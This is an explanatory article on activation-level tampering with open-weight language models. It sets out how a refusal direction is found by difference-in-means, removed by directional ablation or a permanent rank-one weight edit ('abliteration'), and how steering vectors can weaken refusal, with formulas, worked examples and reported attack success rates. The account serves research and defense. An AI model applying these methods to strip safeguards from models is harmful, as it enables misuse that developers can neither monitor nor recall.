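# Activation-level tampering with open-weight models and the limits of localized defenses

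## Open weights and the parts of a model an attacker can change

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Tampering means changing the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, after release so that it behaves differently. The usual target is refusal, the model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Some tampering requires no further training. The attacker records a language model's activations, finds a pattern associated with refusal, and removes it. Researchers have proposed a range of defenses, but how well any of them can work depends on what the attacker can change, and someone who has downloaded a model can change nearly everything.

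### What a download contains

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of release options that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to full publication of weights, code and training data. Most models that people call open source are partway along this scale, because their developers publish the weights but keep the training code and data private. The missing code and data hardly matter for tampering, since an attacker needs only the weights.

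Take gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file takes up 60.8 GiB and holds 116.8 billion parameters, arranged in 36 layers. OpenAI also published the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces called tokens from a vocabulary of 201,088, and the chat format that marks where each message begins and who wrote it. Training the model took 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 processors. Running it takes one processor with 80 GB of memory. (That gap is a large part of why open weights are useful to people who could never have trained the model themselves, and an attacker benefits from it just as much.)

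### The residual stream and activations

Like most current language models, gpt-oss-120b is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, in this case a list of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vector through the layers in order. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing this process that much later work has adopted. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP, which transforms what is already at the token. Both do their work by addition. A block reads the running vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

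$$h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_K = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_K$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $F_k$ is the output of block $k$, and $K$ is the number of blocks. The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts $h_K$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses those scores to select the next token.

Because each block adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions than in single coordinates. They developed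 their theory on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but large models use the same additive design.

An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token. The model computes new activations for each prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Anyone running the model on their own machine can print an activation or replace it before the next layer uses it.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than transformers. In early word-vector models, subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) traces to 2013 work by Mikolov and colleagues. The shared difference serves as a direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to activations inside language models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model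 Representations* (2026) writes an activation as $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, with one vector for each concept present. The dot product $r \cdot h$ measures how strongly the activation expresses a concept whose direction is the unit vector $r$. A single activation usually has a dot product well above zero with many directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

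The hypothesis matters for tampering because, if an activation is a sum of this kind, someone with access to it can add or remove a term. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims about linear representation are well defined only for a specific model, a specific location inside it, a stated definition of the feature and a particular dataset. The shorthand "the direction for X" leaves these conditions unstated.

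### How refusal gets into the weights

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. Post-training teaches it to do both. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) names the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In preference training, people or another model compare candidate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a variant called deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

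Post-training seems to change a model's outputs much more than its stored factual knowledge. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by locating facts inside models before and after post-training. They recorded a model's activations on a true statement, such as that Paris is in France. Then they gave it a false one, that Seattle is in France, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the true statement. They mapped where the fact is stored by finding which swaps moved the model's output from "false" toward "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, but the direction associated with refusal differed between the two models.

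*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports a more behavioral result for models that read images. Two post-training methods made the models decline more of the questions that the picture could not answer, raising the rate to between 84% and 95%. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most about two points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The parallel with refusing harmful requests is only suggestive, because the models were declining unanswerable questions.

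Refusal training also appears to act mostly at the start of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established that a safety-trained model's output probabilities differ from its base model's almost exclusively over the first few tokens. Once the model is past those tokens, little remains to stop it from answering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings come from selected models and settings and do not establish that post-training changes only style. The findings are still consistent with the view that refusal training governs whether the model answers and leaves the knowledge needed for the answer largely in place.

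### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that outside safety testers might receive into three levels: black-box (prompts and outputs), grey-box (some view of the internals, plus fine-tuning on custom data) and white-box (full access, including the ability to change internal states). The same scale works for attackers, with the grey-box level split in two.

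A person who can only send prompts faces every safeguard the developer has. *INSEP* (2026) lists input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access in addition to trained refusal. The developer can also replace the model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

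A fine-tuning service lets a customer train a hosted model on the customer's own examples. At this level trained refusal stops being dependable. Qi and colleagues jailbroke GPT-3.5 with as few as ten examples, a result that Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The provider still sees the training data, though, and can filter what the new model produces or close the account. (Reliably spotting harmful training data that a customer has disguised remains an open problem, according to Casper and colleagues.)

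An attacker who can read a model's activations can compare its internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts and find where they differ. Reading activations does not disable any safeguards by itself, but the developer can no longer keep these differences secret. Few outsiders can read the activations of a hosted frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as highly limited, even for professional evaluators.

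The last level is the ability to change activations and weights. A developer could in principle allow this under supervision on its own servers, but a downloaded model comes with no supervision and includes all the lower levels of access. Input and output filters are separate programs, so a user who runs the model alone can leave them out; Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. The developer cannot monitor use because it receives no traffic, and it has no account to ban and no way to recall the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that after release it could neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month.

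In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI go through the same losses and conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is slightly too strong, because the framework elsewhere ranks filtering hazardous training data among the most durable defenses available. More accurately, the only technical safeguards downloaded with the model are those built into its weights.

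The framework divides attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organizations with resources comparable to the developer's. Most users lack the skill to alter a model, but according to the framework this offers limited reassurance, because a capable team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download.

### What counts as activation-level tampering

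Che and colleagues define model tampering attacks as those that modify a model's activations or weights, unlike attacks that only search for a damaging input. Activation-level tampering is a narrower category that changes activations directly, or changes weights using a direction read from activations, without training by gradient descent. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes an attacker of this type, who can inspect the weights, record activations on harmful and harmless prompts, alter activations during a run, and edit the weights afterward, but does not fine-tune. The paper treats this kind of attack as the dominant way to remove refusal from open-weight models, because public tools have made it easy.

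| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt jailbreak | The wording of the request | Prompts only | No |
| Prefilling | The opening words of the model's own answer | An interface that allows it, or the weights | No |
| Harmful fine-tuning | The weights, using harmful examples | A fine-tuning service, or the weights | Yes |
| Activation-level tampering | Activations, or weights through a direction | Full internal access | No |

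Prefilling is the easiest of these attacks to misclassify. It works because refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens, which the attacker writes for the model, but it only supplies text and leaves the model's computation unaltered. The activation perturbations that Che and colleagues tested are a borderline case. They leave the weights alone, but they require an optimization search in advance, which plain direction removal does not.

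Attacking a model itself can be far more effective than attacking its input. Che and colleagues took a model that scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and applied unlearning, training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model. The unlearning method that did best overall lowered the score to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The strongest of five input attacks raised it only to 0.28, while the strongest tampering attack raised it to 0.66. Fine-tuning attacks were especially effective in these experiments, so the results reflect the effect of access to the weights in general, not of activation-level methods alone.

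*TamperBench* (2026) counts tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities, because a model that loses those abilities is of little use to an attacker. It also distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for an ordinary purpose.

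### Localized safeguards

A localized safeguard is a safety behavior that depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. An attacker who can find and disable that part can remove the behavior while keeping most of the model's other abilities. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects evidence that much of current safety training produces safeguards like this. Huang and colleagues traced the safety behavior of Llama models to 50 attention heads (the units that make up an attention block). Chen and colleagues attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to about 5% of neurons, and Kazemi and colleagues found that a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards. These parts vary widely in size, and 5% of the neurons in a large model is still a lot of neurons.

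OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* describes an open-weight model that classifies content against a written policy. A separate filter like this is easy to identify and remove, but it is an external safeguard, not a localized one, because it is not part of the model that writes the answers. The distinction matters because a developer can try to retrain a model so that its refusals depend on more of the network, but training cannot make a user run a separate filter.

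The other case is refusal behavior carried by one direction in the residual stream, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported. In a stream as wide as that of gpt-oss-120b, this direction would be one dimension out of 2,880, and an attacker can estimate it from activations. Many layers may write to it and many may read from it, so no particular block of weights is the safeguard. The direction still counts as a part of the model, so the term has to include directions in activation space as well as heads and neurons. Finding such a part shows only that some refusal behavior depends on it. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that localization does not turn safety as a whole into an add-on filter.

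An attacker with a downloaded copy also has what *INSEP* calls "effectively unbounded offline compute". A safeguard that stops 99 attempts out of 100 may be adequate on a hosted service, because the provider has a fair chance of noticing the failed attempts and closing the account. With a downloaded model, nobody sees the 99 failures, and the one success gives the attacker an altered copy to keep and pass on. A defense for open weights therefore has to work against an attacker who holds the whole model, cannot be observed, and can try as often as they like.

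## Finding and removing the refusal direction

In April 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their co-authors reported that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations almost entirely stops it from refusing harmful requests. An attacker with the model's weights therefore needs very little else to remove refusal. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

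The group was originally looking for a "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads that produce refusals, rather than trying to build an attack. In their first public account, a blog post titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they describe finding the circuit's rough outline but learning little from it, so they tried a simpler idea. They thought that harmful requests, however varied, might all produce one shared signal in the residual stream, and that the model refuses whenever that signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should prevent refusals, and adding it to a harmless request should cause one.

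The post acknowledges that much of the groundwork already existed. Zou and colleagues had extracted "harmfulness" directions from Vicuna 13B, and adding one raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had found a refusal direction that changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but steering with it did not get the model to comply with harmful requests in free text. Arditi and colleagues added a method for removing the direction that worked on free text, and a way to make the removal permanent.

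### The difference in means

The method starts with two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs the model on both sets and records its activations at the same layer and token position each time. Let $\mu$ be the average activation on the harmful requests and $\nu$ the average on the harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector is

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

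The length of $r$ shows how far apart the two averages are. The unit vector $\hat r$ keeps the direction and drops the length.

Averaging matters here because any single activation reflects a request's topic, wording and much else. Over many requests these features mostly cancel, and what remains is whatever separates the harmful set from the harmless one. (If the harmful requests also happened to be longer, say, the difference would pick that up too.)

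Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and they average $\mu = (4, 3, 3)$ on harmful requests and $\nu = (2, 2, 1)$ on harmless ones. Then $r = \mu - \nu = (2, 1, 2)$. Its length is $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 4} = 3$, so $\hat r = (\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.

A real model yields a different $r$ at each layer and position, so there are many candidates. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the one that performed best on a separate set of requests. A good candidate had to prevent refusal when removed, cause refusal when added, and otherwise change the model's behavior as little as possible. Because of this selection, their results show that each model has at least one direction with these effects, but not that every difference in means has them.

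Unlike harmful fine-tuning, the procedure needs no examples of harmful answers, only requests.

### Directional ablation

Directional ablation removes from an activation $h$ its component along $\hat r$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

The formula subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains. Suppose the invented model produces the activation $h = (5, 4, 2)$ on a new harmful request.

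1. The component along the direction is $\hat r \cdot h = \tfrac13(2\cdot 5 + 1\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 2) = 6$.
2. Six times the unit vector is $6\hat r = (4, 2, 4)$.
3. Subtracting gives $h' = (5, 4, 2) - (4, 2, 4) = (1, 2, -2)$.
4. As a check, $\hat r \cdot h' = \tfrac13(2 + 2 - 4) = 0$.

All three numbers changed, although the calculation removed only one direction. Information perpendicular to that direction survives. Suppose the model represents some other concept along $s = (1, 0, -1)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. The reading along $s$ is the same before ablation, $s \cdot h = 5 - 2 = 3$, and after it, $s \cdot h' = 1 + 2 = 3$. If a concept's direction overlaps with $\hat r$, some of its information is lost. Along $(1, 0, 0)$, for example, the reading drops from 5 to 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly perpendicular, which gives some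 reason to expect that removing one will leave most others nearly intact. Whether that holds for the concepts a model actually uses has to be measured.

In the example, the average harmful activation has a component of about 5.7 along $\hat r$, and the average harmless one has about 2.7. Ablation sets this component to zero in every activation, a value that may be typical of neither group. It therefore doesn't make harmful requests look like harmless ones to the rest of the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a weakness, because the resulting activations are not guaranteed to be meaningful to later layers. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, produced nonsense under plain ablation, though the transformers in the original study stayed coherent.

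The opposite intervention, activation addition, adds the vector to the activation: $h' = h + r$. In the invented model, adding $r$ to the average harmless activation $(2, 2, 1)$ gives $(4, 3, 3)$, the average harmful activation.

Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and token position but addition at only one layer. One addition is enough because the residual stream carries the vector forward, but if a direction were removed only once, a later block could write it back.

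### From a run-time change to a permanent edit

Ablation as described so far happens while the model runs, so the attacker's software has to intervene in every computation. The same effect is available from a one-time change to the weights. Each block computes some internal vector $a$ and writes $Wa$ to the residual stream, where $W$ is the block's output matrix. Replace $W$ with

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

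The edited block then writes

$$W'a = Wa - (\hat r \cdot Wa)\,\hat r$$

which is the ablation formula applied to the block's output. Since $\hat r \cdot \hat r = 1$, it follows that

$$\hat r \cdot W'a = \hat r\cdot Wa - \hat r\cdot Wa = 0$$

The attacker makes the same change to the matrix that produces each token's starting vector, and to any constants the blocks add. The residual stream is then a sum of terms with no component along $\hat r$, so it has none either. The edited model and the model ablated at run time start from the same vector, so the first block computes the same $a$ in both, and the same reasoning applies to each later block. Their outputs are therefore identical, and any measurement of run-time ablation also applies to the edit.

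Arditi and colleagues call the edit weight orthogonalization and describe it as rank-one, meaning that the change to each matrix is the product of one column and one row. Each change is therefore very simple, although the edit applies to matrices throughout the model.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses both versions interchangeably, including on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but points out that they correspond to different threat models. Run-time ablation requires someone who can alter activations during each run. An edited model is an ordinary file that runs in ordinary software, so a person can download and use it without knowing what a refusal direction is.

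This permanent form of the technique became popular under the name abliteration. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, explains the name as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration" and applies it to any removal of a model's capacity to refuse. In its narrower sense, abliteration means editing the model's weights to remove a refusal direction.

The original group did not expect much demand for direction removal. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, reasoned that anyone determined to remove a model's refusals could already do so cheaply by fine-tuning. He later wrote that this had been a mistake, probably because direction removal is even easier and cheaper. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the model-hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Responding to the removal of guardrails from one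 of its models, Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models", according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

### The effect on refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were aligned by either fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi) or preference optimization (Gemma and Llama), so a positive result across all of them could not be specific to one training method.

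In the first test, they gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware and disinformation. They ran each model with and without ablation and scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This measure is crude because an answer can avoid every stock phrase and still be evasive or incoherent. The safety score is the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, classifies as safe.

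Without ablation, the models refused nearly all the requests. Ablation reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers in all 13 models. For Llama-3 8B, the refusal score dropped from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The gap between 0.01 and 0.15 suggests that some answers contained neither a stock refusal nor clearly harmful content. Neither score measures whether a harmful answer is accurate enough to help anyone.

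Ablation appears to do more than stop a model from producing certain phrases. The safety score is evidence of this because it does not depend on those phrases. The researchers also checked directly and found that an edited model could still write standard refusal wording.

They then used 159 harmful tasks from a second benchmark, HarmBench, to compare the weight edit with other attacks. They measured attack success rate, the share of answers that HarmBench's classifier scores as having got past refusal. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's first message.

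| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The default Llama-2 system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while the short Qwen prompt doesn't. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edited Llama-2 models had lost their trained refusal but could still follow instructions, including the one to avoid harmful content. The system prompt gives defenders no protection, since anyone running the model can delete it. But a model without its refusal direction can still decline harmful requests for another reason.

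On the Qwen models with their system prompt in place, the edit did about as well as GCG, an attack that searches for a separate adversarial string to append to each request. GCG's success rate was 79.5% on Qwen 7B and 83.5% on Qwen 14B. Unlike GCG, the edit is made once and applies to every later request. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers also found that strings of this kind suppress the refusal direction as information moves between tokens, so a text-only attack appears to interfere with the same signal that ablation deletes.

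For the opposite test, the researchers added $r$ to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answered these instructions now refused. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. The first version of the experiment, in the April blog post, is slightly stronger evidence than the later one that adding the direction causes refusal, because the researchers had chosen each direction only by how well removing it prevented refusal.

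Later studies have reproduced the main effect. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, found that abliteration lowered the refusal rates of undefended Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models by 70 to 80%. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that removing the direction lowered refusal and steering along it raised refusal, both consistent with the original result.

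### The cost to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues also ran the original and edited models on standard tests of ability. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (school science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
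| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, and about as many rose as fell. On TruthfulQA, all five models scored slightly lower. Its questions test whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are fairly close to the material that refusal training covers. The refusal direction may therefore also affect how models answer these questions.

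*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests this more directly using WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of choosing the correct letter essentially unchanged. When the same material was presented as open-ended questions, removing the direction made the model less likely to refuse the items it had mostly refused before. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely in place.

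Tests of ability can miss changes in judgment, however. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two recent models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with abliterated copies published by a third party. The models had to predict whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in the coming week, using identical briefing material. Fafuła chose this task because it is close to a coin flip, so any consistent difference would reflect inclination rather than skill. The original models never refused the task in 10,800 decisions, so there was no refusal for abliteration to remove.

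The abliterated copies still behaved differently from the originals. They predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticizing their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen. Broken formatting does not explain the shifts, since the Qwen copy followed the output instructions exactly as well as the original. The study covers only two models and one publisher's edits, and the publisher's procedure may differ from the plain edit of 2024. But it is good evidence that abliteration can change more than refusals even when benchmark scores stay nearly identical.

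### Necessary, sufficient, or the whole mechanism

The experiments in the 2024 paper support only two of three claims that should be kept separate. The paper's title is easy to read as a claim that refusal *is* a direction.

The first claim is that the direction is necessary for refusal. The evidence within the tests is strong, since removing the direction made models of very different sizes and origins mostly stop refusing plainly harmful requests. The Llama-2 models were a partial exception, because they still refused many requests when given a system prompt with instructions to be careful. This is the only one of the three claims that an attacker needs, since making a model comply doesn't require an explanation of how it used to refuse.

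The results on harmless requests support the second claim, that the direction is sufficient to induce refusal. It is sufficient only in a working chat model, because the vector does not contain the words of a refusal. The later layers still have to produce them, as in the reply about the dangers of yoga.

The third claim, that the direction is the whole mechanism, does not follow from the other two. Removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, but neither result shows how the model produces the direction or whether refusal has other mechanisms. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* does not make the third claim. It describes its account as "far from a complete understanding" because it was not known how a model computes the direction from the text of a request or converts it into a refusal. The paper also leaves open what the direction represents.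 "Refusal direction" is a label of convenience, and the vector might represent harm, danger, or nothing a person would recognize.

Later evidence counts against the third claim more directly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a single safety-related direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and testing them on several kinds of request that models decline. Afterward, the models refused almost no harmful requests on ordinary safety topics. They still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that models decline for reasons other than safety, so something besides that direction was producing those refusals. The samples of these non-safety requests were small, at 47 per category, and the researchers chose requests that Gemma had refused, so the Llama and Qwen figures are not clean before-and-after comparisons. A separate question is whether the remaining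 refusals depend on a few more directions or on a larger structure.

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction already present in base models, before any refusal training. This is consistent with a model learning to tell harmful text from harmless text during its original training, with post-training only connecting that distinction to refusal. However, Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions of base and chat models differ, which does not fit this explanation neatly. Both findings could be true if the base model already represents harm and post-training changes how the later layers use that information, but neither study establishes whether this happens.

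## Steering a model while it runs

Directional ablation deletes part of an activation, whereas steering adds something to it. A steering vector $v$ is a direction in activation space associated with some behavior. Anyone who can change a model's activations can add a multiple of that vector while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behavior. Arditi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ when they added the refusal vector $r$ to make models refuse harmless requests.

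The invented three-number model, with $\hat r = (\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, shows how steering differs from ablation. Suppose three requests produce the activations below, and an attacker who wants less refusal steers with $v = \hat r$ and $\alpha = -6$. This subtracts $(4, 2, 4)$ from every activation.

| Activation | Component along $\hat r$ | After ablation | After steering, $\alpha = -6$ | After steering, $\alpha = -12$ |
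|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(6, 5, 5)$ | 9 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| $(5, 4, 2)$ | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| $(1, 3, 2)$ | 3 | 0 | −3 | −9 |

Ablation subtracts a different amount from each of the three activations, so their components along $\hat r$ all become zero. Steering subtracts $6\hat r$ from each, which preserves the differences between them but leaves one with some of its refusal component and another with a component well below zero. Adding $6\hat r$ back would undo the steering exactly, but the original components can't be recovered from the ablated activations.

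Ablating a second time changes nothing, but steering can always be made stronger, and too much of it ruins the output. At $\alpha = -60$ the second activation becomes $(-35, -16, -38)$ and the third $(-39, -17, -38)$, so the differences between the two requests are now small compared with the added vector. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a real model, Falcon3-7B. It complied with a harmful request most often at a moderate steering strength, and less often beyond that because its answers turned into nonsense.

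Steering also leaves the weight file unchanged, since the software running the model does the adding. (This is a matter of convenience more than principle. Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, describe adding a vector to a single bias term, a constant that is part of the model's parameters, so an attacker can store constant steering in the weights too.)

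### Where steering vectors come from

Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from pretrained language models in 2022. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) presented a way to steer without optimization. The same year, Zou and colleagues set out a broader program of reading and controlling a model's internal representations, which they named representation engineering.

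Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, came in December 2023 and has become a standard way to make a steering vector. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from pairs of examples, one showing a behavior and the other its opposite. (Rimsky and Panickssery are the same researcher.) In the usual version, both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question $p$ and differ only in the answer letter, $y_+$ or $y_-$. The vector is the average difference between the activations at that letter:

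$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(p_i, y_{i+}) - h(p_i, y_{i-})\big]$$

An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so the arithmetic is the same as for the refusal direction. Pairing adds control over the data because each question appears on both sides, so its topic and length cancel exactly instead of only roughly.

### Steering for other purposes can weaken refusal

People also steer models for reasons other than tampering, such as making answers more truthful or changing the writing style. To test whether this ordinary use affects safety, Korznikov and colleagues first added random vectors to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models. They then gave the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the unsteered models had refused. The steered models complied between 1% and 13% of the time, depending on the model and the request. For Llama3.1-8B,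 the average compliance rate over 1,000 random directions and 100 requests was 4.6%, at a steering strength that lowered its general-knowledge accuracy by less than 1%.

They then tried directions with a recognizable meaning, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Steering Llama3.1-8B with a "Portuguese" feature had the intended effect on its language, but the model also answered a harmful request it had previously refused. Across the benchmark, features produced the same 4.6% compliance as random vectors. On a single test request, compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with features. This is fairly good evidence that meaningful directions are no safer than random ones, but only weak evidence that they are more dangerous.

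Of the 1,000 features tested, 817 got at least one of the 100 requests answered. That number sounds worse than it is. At an average rate of 4.6%, a feature succeeds four or five times in 100 tries, so it would be odd if most features never succeeded. The more troubling result for a provider is how little one success predicts another. The most effective feature worked on only 35 requests, and features that worked on one category of harm often failed on the next, so a short list of test prompts would miss many of them. (An attacker has less of a problem here: Korznikov and colleagues also found that combining weak random vectors can produce one that works on many requests.)

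Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied the case where a provider does the steering and the attacker can only send prompts. They steered three open-weight chat models toward either fewer refusals of harmless requests or correctly formatted JSON. Both kinds of steering worked. Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its rate of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. But the steered models were easier to jailbreak, and automated prompt attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time in some cases. Xiong and colleagues think this happens because steering pushes the first few tokens of the answer away from a refusal. This fits the evidence that refusal training acts mostly on those tokens, and it would explain why steering toward JSON affects safety at all.

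Another explanation is that some steering vectors happen to point partly against the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, using CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates added, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the vector. For five of the models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in these effects under one of the templates. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.

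A correlation that strong suggests an easy repair, ablating $\hat r$ from the steering vector before adding it. Li and colleagues tried this, and for models above 3 billion parameters it typically reduced the effect on attack success by only 15% to 25%. So overlap with the refusal direction predicts well which vectors weaken refusal, but removing the overlap leaves most of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. Korznikov and colleagues had already found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a known refusal direction. There seems to be more than one way to disturb refusal, and they can't all be found from the refusal direction alone.

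A more flexible repair may work better. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, uses optimization to find the part of a steering vector that harms safety, and reports that this part contributes little to the vector's intended purpose. The repair would help someone who wants to steer a model safely, but an attacker has no reason to use it.

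### Safeguards against fine-tuning, tested without fine-tuning

Much of the work on tamper resistance has concentrated on harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, from a workshop at the same conference, examines whether the resulting safeguards also hold when the attacker does no training. It covers three open-weight models:

- Qwen3.5-9B, which has no special protection against tampering.
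- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into pretraining, the model's original training on text, instead of leaving it all to post-training.
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to ruin the model's abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

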